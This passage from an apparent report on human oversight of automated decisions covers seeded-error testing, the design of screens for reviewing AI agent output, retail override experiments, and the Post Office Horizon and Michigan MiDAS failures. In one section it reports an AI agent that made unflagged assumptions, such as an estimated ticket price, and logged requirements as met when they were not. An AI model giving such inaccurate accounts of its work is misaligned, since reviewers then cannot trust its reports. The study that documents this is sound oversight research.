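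*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* provides the best evidence on whether such scores mean anything. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million seeded images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software put a seeded image into 2.9 per cent of bags, and screeners knew it was monitoring them. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security.

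Screeners who did better on the seeded images also did better in the covert tests. A seeded-image score one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average screener and a good one) was associated with almost 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the seeded images. Scores from seeded errors therefore seem better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real errors get through.

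Comparing individuals takes many seeds. About 100 per screener were enough for a rough comparison, in which 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences in skill. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80 per cent if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, which took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the period. A clerk who gets 20 seeded invoices a month would need at least eight months to reach that range. Ten such clerks together get 200 a month, enough to measure the department's detection rate to within about seven percentage points. An accounts department should probably use seeds to test its review process and use other methods to rank clerks.

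Seeding may also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10 per cent of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, students missed fewer Ts in the ordinary displays. They did not raise more false alarms, whereas participants in the earlier experiments with short bursts of targets did.

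However, the benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. Those whose seeded displays contained only one of the two letters got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the seeded displays, but they did not inspect more of the display. If the same happens with invoices, clerks at a firm that seeds only wrong prices will get better at finding wrong prices but not at noticing a double freight charge.

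The seeds should therefore resemble silent errors that the firm has found, from several causes. An invoice that breaks the 2 per cent limit would be a poor seed, because the software would have stopped it. Even airports struggle to make seeds realistic. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of the images looked artificial. People can also learn to recognise individual seeds, so their scores may rise even if their skill doesn't. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of its images every year, but screeners' scores still rose so much that it became harder to tell the best screeners from the good ones.

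Seeded errors can also give false reassurance. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as seeded images may assume a bag is safe once the software shows that it has not inserted anything. A clerk could similarly start treating every suspicious invoice as a test. The firm must also make sure it never pays a seeded invoice. Seeded errors measure only the detection rate, so the firm has to include some invoices it knows to be right if it wants to learn how often reviewers make wrong corrections.

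### Reviewing an AI agent's work

An invoice fits on one screen, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps to produce an answer. In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published three studies of how to present such work for review, using Microsoft's Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

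The first study used the agent's ordinary log, which lists every step and includes screenshots. Participants found it long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. Some errors came from assumptions that the agent made without flagging them. In six of the 12 attempts, it estimated the aquarium's price for children because it could not find the real one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed.

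In the second study, the researchers tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met or not, along with the assumptions behind the answer. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, and only two wrong answers, so some of this gap may come from the tasks. Still, the order makes sense, because a flowchart can look reasonable even if the agent carried out a step badly, whereas a list of requirements directs attention to the result.

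The third study, cited earlier for its finding on confidence, tested the list with 12 new people. Each person reviewed four answers with the ordinary log and four with a display that added the requirements and assumptions to the log, each linked to the relevant text and screenshot. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | Requirements and assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
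| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when recognising an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row is derived from the published averages. Participants recognised the same number of errors with both displays, and the small difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected when they used the ordinary log. With so few participants, the difference in speed could be due to chance. The rise in confidence among those who missed an error is more worrying, because people who feel sure are less likely to ask a colleague.

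Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks next to the requirements contributed. The researchers had prepared the display by hand and ticked each requirement that the agent had logged as met, even if it wasn't, so participants saw the agent's own claims in a more convincing form. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which few reviewers would have time to do at work, and this may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

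### What a review screen should show

These results suggest showing reviewers evidence they can check, and being careful with anything that looks like a verdict from the software. If the chair invoice now passes under the new freight rule and appears in the monthly sample, the screen might contain the following.

| Part of the screen | Content for the chair invoice |
| --- | --- |
| Requirements | Price agrees with the order; goods have arrived; contract allows the freight charge |
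| Evidence | The order, receiving record and contract, each open at the relevant line |
| Missing information | No carrier's receipt for the freight |
| Assumptions | This is the only freight charge for this order |
| Answers | Right, wrong, can't tell |

The assumption is probably the most useful line, because it points to the double freight charge that replaying this rule revealed. Several participants in the Microsoft studies asked for more information of this kind, including what the agent had failed to find and which sources it had not consulted. The screen should show a tick only if an independent record confirms that the requirement was met. If the only evidence is the software's own conclusion, the item should stay unticked for the reviewer to decide.

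Requirements also need wording that a reviewer can apply. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues missed most broken rules even though the list of rules was on screen. A question such as "Does this figure cover the whole company?", shown next to the figure and the passage that answers it, might work better than a general list, although the experiment did not test this.

Marking a result as wrong should take no more effort than marking it as right. Beck and colleagues found that participants who had to supply the correct value missed more errors, and suggest having one group judge the results and another correct them. But those participants were no less accurate overall (68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others), which weakens the case for separate groups. Separating the tasks still makes sense for a monthly sample, because its purpose is to find errors and a colleague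 can check each suspected error before anyone changes a payment.

Before adopting a new screen, the firm should test it on invoices with seeded errors. Reviewers' opinions are not enough, because a display can raise their confidence without helping them catch more errors. If half the reviewers use the current screen and half use the new one, on the same sample of seeded errors and invoices known to be right, the firm can compare detection rates and wrong corrections.

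## Overriding automated decisions in firms

Nobody can look up the right price for a winter coat or the number of brake pads a shop will sell next year, so a reviewer can't check these decisions the way they would check an invoice against a contract. When a manager overrides the software on such a question, the firm has to judge the override by how much more or less money it makes than the software's decision would have. The firm can measure this by blocking some overrides at random and comparing the results. A few retailers that tried this found that some overrides lost a lot of money and others made a lot, and that they could partly predict which.

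### How managers change prices at Zalando

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer that employed three of the four researchers. Zalando's software sets a discount of 0 to 70 per cent for each product in each country and updates it weekly. It forecasts demand at 15 possible discounts, then looks for the prices that make the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Fixed limits called guardrails stop it from exceeding a maximum discount or changing a price too much in one week.

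Category managers see the software's price and can propose a bigger discount. Each knows a small part of the range well, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and may spot a trend before it shows up in the sales data. They propose the same discount for every country, which saves work but ignores differences between markets. Pricing managers then approve or reject the proposals for their country in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country's business, so nobody reviews the individual overrides. At the time, overrides covered about 7 per cent of prices and 7 per cent of profit.

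### What happened when Zalando blocked overrides

Zalando did not want the first experiment to block overrides that might be valuable, so the researchers used only the half of the proposals that a model had ranked lowest by expected effect on profit. These proposals covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. The researchers divided the products into groups of similar items and blocked the overrides in a random half of the groups for 15 days. The category managers did not know about the experiment.

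Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30 per cent and cut sales by 65 per cent and revenue by 60 per cent, but increased profit by 237 per cent. The managers had evidently been selling a lot of clothes for very little profit or at a loss.

The 237 per cent does not mean that Zalando more than tripled its profit. It covers only the products in the experiment, and Huelden and colleagues calculated it as follows:

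(profit with overrides blocked − profit with overrides) / |profit with overrides|

The vertical bars mean that the formula ignores a minus sign. If the products would have lost €100 with the overrides, an increase of 237 per cent means that they earned €137 without them. If they would have earned €100, they earned €337. The paper gives no amounts in euros, but the base was probably small, because with the overrides half of these products would have made a profit and half a loss, partly cancelling each other out. Even a moderate gain is a large percentage of a small base.

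The second experiment ran for 13 days and covered the whole range of about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group. Blocking them had no significant effect on profit across all products, including the large majority that had no override. The table shows the effects on products for which managers had proposed and approved an override, along with the result of the first experiment.

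| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit | 95% confidence interval for profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment: less promising half | −65% | −60% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Second experiment: all | −39% | −38% | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| Second experiment: less promising half | −27% | −21% | +10% | −9% to +30% |
| Second experiment: more promising half | −50% | −51% | −32% | −54% to −11% |

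Blocking all the overrides may well have cost money, since most of the interval lies below zero. The clearest result is the loss from blocking the more promising half. The gain of about 10 per cent from blocking the less promising half could be due to chance. These were the same kind of overrides as in the first experiment, so a firm that starts blocking bad overrides should not expect anything like 237 per cent.

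Both experiments were also short. Blocking a discount leaves more clothes unsold, and a coat still in the warehouse in spring may need a larger discount, which a two-week comparison could miss.

### Predicting which overrides will pay

Zalando could rank the overrides because its software already forecasts demand at different discounts. For each proposal, the software can estimate the difference in profit between its own price and the manager's. In an invented example, two coats each normally sell for €100 and cost the firm €60.

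| | Coat A | Coat B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software's price, 10% off | 100 sold, €3,000 profit | 50 sold, €1,500 profit |
| Manager's price, 30% off | 200 sold, €2,000 profit | 400 sold, €4,000 profit |
| Expected effect of the override | −€1,000 | +€2,500 |

In the example, the software could forecast a better result from the manager's price for coat B than from its own because a guardrail stops it from changing a discount by more than 10 percentage points a week. Such limits protect the firm from bad forecasts, but they also block some good prices. Huelden and colleagues believe this explains why some overrides were so profitable. The manager's judgement and the software's forecast independently support the larger discount, which makes it safer to exceed the limit.

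The researchers attribute many of the bad overrides to the uniform discounts. When they blocked overrides, prices began to vary more between countries. Zalando might therefore avoid some losses just by letting category managers choose the countries where a discount applies.

The ranking was informative in both experiments. Even among the unpromising overrides in the first experiment, blocking the better half gained 58 per cent less profit than blocking the worse half. Zalando did not test blocking only the bad overrides across its whole range, but the estimates from the second experiment imply that doing so would have raised profit on the overridden products by roughly 5 per cent. Those products made about 7 per cent of Zalando's profit, so the company's total profit would have risen by around 0.3 per cent, with a real possibility of no gain.

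### Buyers who know about new car parts

Zalando's method can identify a good override only if the forecast contains the relevant information. Forecasts can leave out a lot, as an experiment at an American car parts retailer shows. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied software that flagged slow-selling parts for removal from stores. The company's buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations and kept the parts in stock. In the experiment, the retailer followed the software in randomly selected stores and the buyers in others. The experiment ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 parts, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

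Overall, the buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. They increased it by more than 23 per cent for parts in their growth stage, which were new to the market, but the overall effect was negative because the great majority of parts were mature or declining.

The software had little information about new parts. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts from a dealer, so the retailer can't tell from its own sales how often a part fails. The dealers order from the manufacturers, which also supply the retailer, and the retailer's buyers hear about those orders in conversation. The retailer could use this knowledge without a prediction model by accepting overrides for new parts and questioning the rest.

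In a later experiment, buyers could change an input instead of the final decision. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied 24 buyers at a spare-parts chain who could correct the sales forecasts for 17,476 products. An algorithm then used these forecasts to make stocking decisions. Profit was 4.92 per cent higher than when the algorithm worked alone, plausibly because the buyers contributed what they knew about demand and left the rest to the software. However, the two experiments involved different decisions, so the type of override may not explain their different effects on profit.

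About two-thirds of the net gain came from the tenth of products that had earned the most in the previous year, and nearly all of it came from the top fifth. The buyers' changes reduced profit on some low-earning products. The chain could have kept almost all the benefit by having buyers review far fewer products.

### When good information still makes a forecast worse

Kesavan and colleagues also explain why a person with useful information can damage a forecast. If *e* is the forecast's error and *a* is the person's adjustment, the variance of the error, a measure of how widely it scatters, changes by

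var(*a*) + 2 cov(*a*, *e*)

The first term is the variance that the adjustments add. The second is negative if people tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The forecasts improve only if the second term removes more variance than the first adds. This happened at the spare-parts chain, where the first term added 2,361 and the second removed 4,130.

An adjustment in the right direction makes a forecast worse if it is more than twice as large as it should be. For example, suppose the forecast for a part is 100 and the shop will sell 120. A buyer who raises the forecast to 110 halves the error, but one who raises it to 150 increases the error from 20 to 30.

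In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where planners adjusted the software's figures. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

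In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments to the software's forecasts typically improved them for only slightly more than half of the products. There was little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to react to irrelevant signals. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for the planners' usual bias improved them.

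These two analyses measure only accuracy, and Kesavan and colleagues found that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily increase profit. The experiments with stores and prices are therefore better evidence of what overrides are worth to a firm.

### Why people override

A firm needs to know why its staff override the software, because similar overrides can have different causes. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes research on warehouse workers whose software recommended which box to use. Some workers chose smaller boxes because they saw that the items would fold or compress, which the software ignored. Others chose larger boxes, perhaps because larger boxes took less effort to pack.

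The best reason to override is private information, such as what the buyers heard about new car parts. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) found signs that advisers at an American university used such information when working with software that identified struggling students. They estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on something the software lacked, such as knowledge of a student's money problems. Their test can show only that advisers may have used this information, not that it made the interventions effective.

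People who distrust an automated system are likely to override it even in many cases where they have no information that it lacks. In interviews, category managers at Zalando said they sometimes doubted the software because they couldn't see how it reached its prices. Fildes and Goodwin mention a large error in the previous forecast as another reason planners make adjustments. But one bad forecast is weak evidence about the next unless the planner knows what went wrong.

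Finally, users may be pursuing a different goal from the one the software was designed for. Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, introduced software that recommended clearance prices. In a 2008 pilot, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. But *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that the managers responsible for each country often ignored its recommendations. In the winter sales of 2010, they followed 61 per cent of them in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46 per cent in franchise countries. Managers often overrode the software by cutting a price it recommended keeping.

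Zara paid these managers in proportion to revenue, so they had no financial reason to pursue anything else. But they were still trying to clear stock, as they had before the software arrived, and their screens displayed stock and sales speed prominently. Each additional week the stock would last made an override about one percentage point more likely. The study measured how often managers disagreed with the software, but not how much each disagreement cost.

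In other cases, the user's goal may be reasonable and the software's target may be incomplete. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle* reports that supermarket managers override demand forecasts to avoid empty shelves. These overrides waste food, but empty shelves can drive away customers. If the software's target doesn't count lost customers, the firm should correct it before blaming the managers.

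Some people may also override automated decisions to look competent. In an experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who worried about their image followed AI advice less often, although they knew it was 85 per cent accurate. Their overall accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points to 78.2 per cent. The researchers roughly calculated that the answers these participants substituted for the advice were right only about a quarter of the time.

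### Asking for a reason

The simplest way to separate these motives is to require a short reason with every override. The firm can then check each kind of reason differently.

| Reason given | How to check it | What to do if it recurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The supplier expects higher demand" | Compare with later sales | Add suppliers' information to the forecast |
| "The software is wrong about this product" | Compare its past errors with the manager's | Fix the fault or show the manager the record |
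| "We need to clear the stock" | Compare with the firm's target | Change the target or explain it |

If people keep giving the same reason for overrides, the configuration probably needs fixing. None of the retailers' experiments tested whether asking for reasons improves overrides. People may pick the first reason on a list, so the firm should check whether overrides with a particular reason make money. If overrides marked "supplier information" are profitable for new parts but not for old ones, the firm can treat the two differently.

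### Limiting overrides

A limit on the number of overrides can make people choose them more carefully. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* with 553 workers at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 vending machines. Software decided how much stock each machine needed. The researchers randomly assigned workers to be allowed no overrides, unlimited overrides or at most two reductions per machine.

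Compared with allowing no overrides, unlimited overrides cut stock by 1.95 per cent but also cut sales by 1.19 per cent. With the limit on overrides, stock fell by 1.28 per cent and sales did not fall, because workers chose better products to override. The benefit was greatest for experienced workers and for products in their growth stage, which fits the results for car parts. The right limit will differ between firms, but this one needed no new model or training.

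In the forecasts that Fildes and colleagues examined in 2009, large adjustments were more useful than small ones, probably because people make them when they have a definite reason. A strict upper limit on the size of overrides would block these and leave all the small, harmful ones. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which surveyed 149 forecasters, however, concludes that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited adjustments. For sales forecasts, a firm could set a minimum size, so that nobody spends time changing 100 to 102, and have someone confirm very large changes. An upper limit still makes sense where a typing error could be expensive, as with payments.

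### Screening and feedback

A firm with a forecast like Zalando's can screen overrides automatically. It could accept those that should increase profit, ask for more evidence when the forecast shows a small loss, and block those that look very costly. The firm should tell managers why it blocked a proposal. Managers at Zalando were unaware of the blocking, which kept the experiment clean, but over months they would notice that their prices had not changed. They might then stop proposing good overrides or exaggerate the discounts to test what the screen accepts.

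Blocking overrides can also make people less willing to use the software, as Dietvorst and colleagues found in experiments. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports the same pattern in a laboratory pricing experiment. This reluctance matters most where staff can choose whether to use a system, as Zara's franchise managers could.

The firm should keep testing the screen by letting through a small random share of the overrides it would normally block. If these start to make money, the screen has become too strict. The software may also learn from them. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a theoretical model, explains that overrides affect the sales data that pricing software learns from. Early overrides can therefore be worth more than their immediate effect on profit.

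Managers also need to find out whether their overrides helped. A coat that sells out after a manager cuts its price might have sold out anyway. The firm can estimate the effect of overrides by randomly withholding, say, one in ten and comparing the results with those of the overrides it applied. It should report averages over many overrides, because any single result may be luck.

Zara's experience suggests that the form of this feedback matters. In 2011 the company began showing managers how much revenue they had earned relative to the original value of their stock. This had no significant effect. The next year it added each manager's own figure from the year before, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points. A number between 0 and 100 probably meant little to them until they could compare it with another.

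Zara made the change everywhere at once, so this estimate depends on comparing franchise managers with the managers of Zara's own shops. The franchise managers who had most often ignored the software changed the most, while those who had followed it most became less compliant. Part of that pattern may be ordinary year-to-year fluctuation. It is better for a firm to show people what their overrides earned than to treat agreement with the software as an achievement in itself, since a buyer with good information ought to disagree.

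Any trial of such rules should run longer than Zalando's two weeks. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports that when a pharmacy chain gave its store managers control over prices, they began to use it only after two months.

### Overrides in an unprecedented event

The main objection to screening is that it may block the override that matters most. A forecast based on past sales can't account for an event that has never happened. Suppose a buyer hears that a supplier's only factory has burned down and wants to order a year's worth of a part immediately. The forecast shows ordinary demand, so the order looks far too large. Wrong data would cause a similar problem. If Allegheny County had used the same faulty risk scores to screen its hotline workers' decisions, it would have blocked many good ones.

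Automated pricing can also fail in ways that any person would recognise, and a screen that stopped people from correcting such prices would be worse than no screen. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook priced at $23 million because software was tracking competitors' prices. In another case, a fault priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000.

The retailers' experiments are weak evidence of how much this protection is worth, because a short trial will rarely include a disaster. The protection could still determine whether blocking overrides is worthwhile. Suppose a screen saves a firm €50,000 a year by blocking bad overrides, but once every five years it blocks a good one that would have prevented a loss of €500,000. The screen then costs the firm an average of €100,000 a year, twice what it saves.

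The firm can keep most of the savings by letting users bypass the screen in an emergency. If the bypass works in four out of five emergencies, the expected loss falls to €20,000 a year. Even if misuse wastes a quarter of the savings, the firm still has a net gain of €17,500 a year. The firm could discourage misuse by requiring users to describe the emergency, limiting the bypass to the affected products and having it expire after a few days unless the user renews it.

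A user should always be able to pause the software or return to the last normal price without a check, because doing so for a day usually costs little. A change that commits the firm to a large purchase or a very low price should require a check even in an emergency.

The screen should also switch off automatically when its forecasts stop working, for example when the software's errors suddenly double across many products, because its assessments of overrides are then much less informative. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, based on data from a large retailer, found that managers could improve forecasts by overriding them selectively when past data were limited or uncertainty was high, but that pressure from others and badly designed incentives could make their overrides harmful. Both influences may be strong in a crisis, so the firm should still record the reasons for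 overrides and their results while the screen is off, so that it can tell afterwards which ones helped.

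## Authority, time, skill and accountability

Buyers and category managers can improve on their software only because their firms let them change its decisions. Many people who are supposed to catch errors lack that power. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that says oversight works only if the overseer has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which an exhausted reviewer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. Most of this depends on the reviewer's organisation, which grants the authority, gives access to the records, sets the hours and decides what happens to somebody who reports an error.

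### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Postmasters ran most of these branches. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Note on background to possible recusal application* (2025) explains that they were not employees and typically had a business of their own, such as a newsagent's, alongside the post office. They were familiar with their tills and customers but did not know the software.

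Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office required the postmaster to pay the difference. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that software faults sometimes made Horizon show losses or gains that did not exist, and that some Fujitsu employees knew this before the branches started using it. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as it arrived.

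The users noticed differences because they could count the cash and compare it with the computer's figure, an independent check that many invoice clerks don't have. But a count can't show what caused a difference. A till that is £1,000 short looks the same whether a customer got too much change, an assistant took the money or the software recorded a deposit twice.

To tell these apart, a postmaster needed records that the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. According to a summary of a 2019 High Court judgment, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the Post Office had reports and systems that postmasters could not use. The Post Office could also request audit data from Fujitsu, which was the only record of keystrokes. Fujitsu also kept logs of incidents and known faults, and a postmaster who could have searched them might have found another branch with the same unexplained loss.

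Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the postmaster knowing. Fujitsu at first denied this in evidence to the court, and its witnesses accepted it only shortly before the trial.

Postmasters also had no power to correct a false figure. They could call a helpline, but the correction had to come from the Post Office, which was also the party demanding the money. One postmaster, Mrs Stubbs, said the Post Office had promised her MP a full investigation. In a passage reproduced in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*, the judge concluded that this investigation seemed to have consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

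Reporting a shortfall was also dangerous because it drew attention to an apparent debt or theft. Between 2000 and 2013, the Post Office used Horizon data to prosecute postmasters and their staff in England and Wales. Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the accused could not obtain that evidence. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted and many thousands were wrongly held liable for losses. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation in 2025, and the inquiry expected that number to rise.

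A single complaint about a shortfall is weak evidence against the software, because carelessness and theft can also cause shortfalls, but a hundred similar complaints are much stronger evidence. Postmasters could not see one another's complaints, and these were brought together only when about 555 postmasters sued. The Post Office could have done this years earlier by logging each disputed shortfall and comparing it with others and with Fujitsu's known faults. It could also have waited to collect the money until somebody had found the cause.

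The hotline workers in Allegheny County also had faulty software, but they could open a family's file and decide against the score. These arrangements probably explain more of the difference in outcome than how alert the two groups were.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

At the Post Office, the people closest to the errors saw them but could not act, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency largely removed the people who might have seen them. In October 2013 the agency introduced software called MiDAS, which looked for discrepancies between what claimants had reported and employers' records. The software sent suspected claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If a claimant didn't answer in time, the software could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, and the state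 collected it from wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped these fully automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed about 62,800 fraud findings from the period. The software had made about 40,200 of them on its own, and 85 per cent of those were wrong. Employees had played some part in the other 22,600 or so, and 44 per cent of those were wrong.

The lower figure suggests that people helped, but it doesn't measure by how much, because employees may have handled different kinds of cases. It also shows that "some human involvement" can guarantee very little. An employee who sees only a discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire has the same evidence as the software.

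MiDAS treated a failure to respond as an admission. An invoice process that did the same might deduct money from any supplier who failed to answer an automated query within ten days. A safer default is to treat an unanswered query as an exception and deduct nothing until a person has confirmed that the supplier received it.

Claimants had to wait until 2022 for Michigan's Supreme Court to rule that they could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights.

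### The power to stop a process

An organisation can give staff the authority to stop an automated process without keeping enough people to do the work by hand. The invoice department from the earlier examples handles 10,000 invoices a month, or about 500 per working day. If processing one by hand takes five minutes, a day's invoices take almost 42 hours, which would require five or six clerks. If the department has kept only two, they can process about 180 invoices a day.

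The two clerks will hesitate to stop the software on a suspicion, and their manager will hesitate to back them. The firm can make the decision easier by planning for a stoppage. Two clerks are enough if they know in advance which 180 invoices can't wait and suppliers have agreed that the rest may be a few days late. It also helps to let staff stop only part of the process, such as payments to one supplier or under one new rule.

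People should be able to stop the process without first proving that the software is wrong. Postmasters had to prove this and lacked the records to do so. A pause of a few hours does little harm in most accounts departments, so a reasonable suspicion should be enough to start one. A manager can then decide whether to continue the pause.

### Time to review

Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which people with a background in psychology or computer science checked grades that an AI model had given to students' answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred focusing on borderline grades or on mistakes that the AI seemed likely to make. The researchers collected participants' opinions but did not compare how many errors each approach caught.

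Participants understandably also wanted a clearer idea of their role. Someone with 15 seconds per answer can look for a pattern of mistakes but can't vouch for each grade, and can't tell from the instruction to "check the AI" which of these is expected.

The same shortage is easy to hide in an accounts department. Suppose a careful review takes five minutes. Reviewing all 1,000 flagged invoices would then take 83 hours a month, but the firm has set aside only 40. In that time, the clerk can review 480 invoices carefully, which would fix about 96 errors if those invoices had the average error rate and the clerk still caught 80 per cent of errors. The clerk could instead skim all 1,000 at 2.4 minutes each, but this would fix more errors only if the clerk still caught more than 38 per cent of them.

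A clerk who has 1,000 invoices to review but time to check only 480 properly can skim them all or leave 520 unchecked. Which is better depends on the invoices, but if the clerk skims, the firm's records show 1,000 approvals and no problem. If the clerk reviews 480 properly, the records show that nobody checked the other 520, and a manager has to decide whether to pay them, delay them or hire somebody. It is better to let clerks mark an invoice as "not reviewed" than to force them to approve or reject it, because otherwise they take the blame for a staffing decision.

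### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

Telling reviewers to be careful is much easier than giving them more time. *Check the box!* (2023) tested two such instructions on 93 people at an Austrian university. Nine in ten were full-time students, mostly in psychology, and only ten participants had any experience in personnel work.

Participants used a dashboard that rated ten applicants for a job, and had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. They did this for two jobs. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it had not recognised an academic title. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening an applicant's details.

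One group received basic instructions. A second also learned that similar systems make errors and that they should check all relevant information. A third learned that European law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility |
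| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning made people open more pages and think more highly of their decisions, but it did not significantly improve their choices. The reminder of responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they did not check more or choose better than the group with basic instructions.

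The first group already got more than four of five choices right, which left little room for improvement. People who spent longer on the detailed pages tended to choose better, so more checking might have helped in a harder task. But conscientious people may also check more and choose better for other reasons.

The reminder was mild compared with real accountability, because nobody's job or reputation depended on the answer. Earlier research found that having to answer for decisions reduces automation bias. This experiment doesn't overturn that, but it does suggest that a sentence in a training manual is not enough. The reminder was mostly about who would be at fault, whereas the warning at least told people to check the underlying information.

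The dashboard's level of summary also made no difference to participants' choices. Half saw one matching score per applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Both displays showed the system's own conclusions, so participants had no independent evidence until they opened the details.

### Why automation removes practice

A reviewer may have authority and time and still lack the skill. In a 1983 paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation itself tends to cause this. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skill and a good sense of what the process is doing. People get both from running the process themselves, which they no longer do once it is automated. Because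 only abnormal situations are left, the operator needs more skill than before but has less opportunity to acquire it.

Better automation makes this worse because failures become rarer. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant may do well because they learned the job by hand, which their successors will not have done. A firm's oversight could therefore work for years, then get worse as experienced staff retire. Strong and Miller had the same worry about order clerks who see only the hard cases.

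*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* extends this argument to people who supervise AI agents. It adds that an agent's user has to work on their own task while approving steps, judging results and foreseeing harm, and that the agent produces more material than anyone can read. If developers train new models on users' approvals, careless ones could also teach those models that mistakes are acceptable.

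The paper cites research in which people who used AI heavily showed weaker critical thinking, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These findings are a reason for concern, but they have limited relevance to accounts work. Brain activity during essay writing, for example, doesn't show whether a clerk can still find a double freight charge.

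In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, 13 of whom had programmed for at least seven years. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the result. Bainbridge's operators, by contrast, mostly waited for something to go wrong.

But the developers found the agent's code hard to review and used shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dissanayake and colleagues designed the silent errors in their coding experiment to pass such tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes developers as "cognitively distant" from the code they have to review. The developers were getting plenty of practice at directing an agent, but less at the coding they had to judge.

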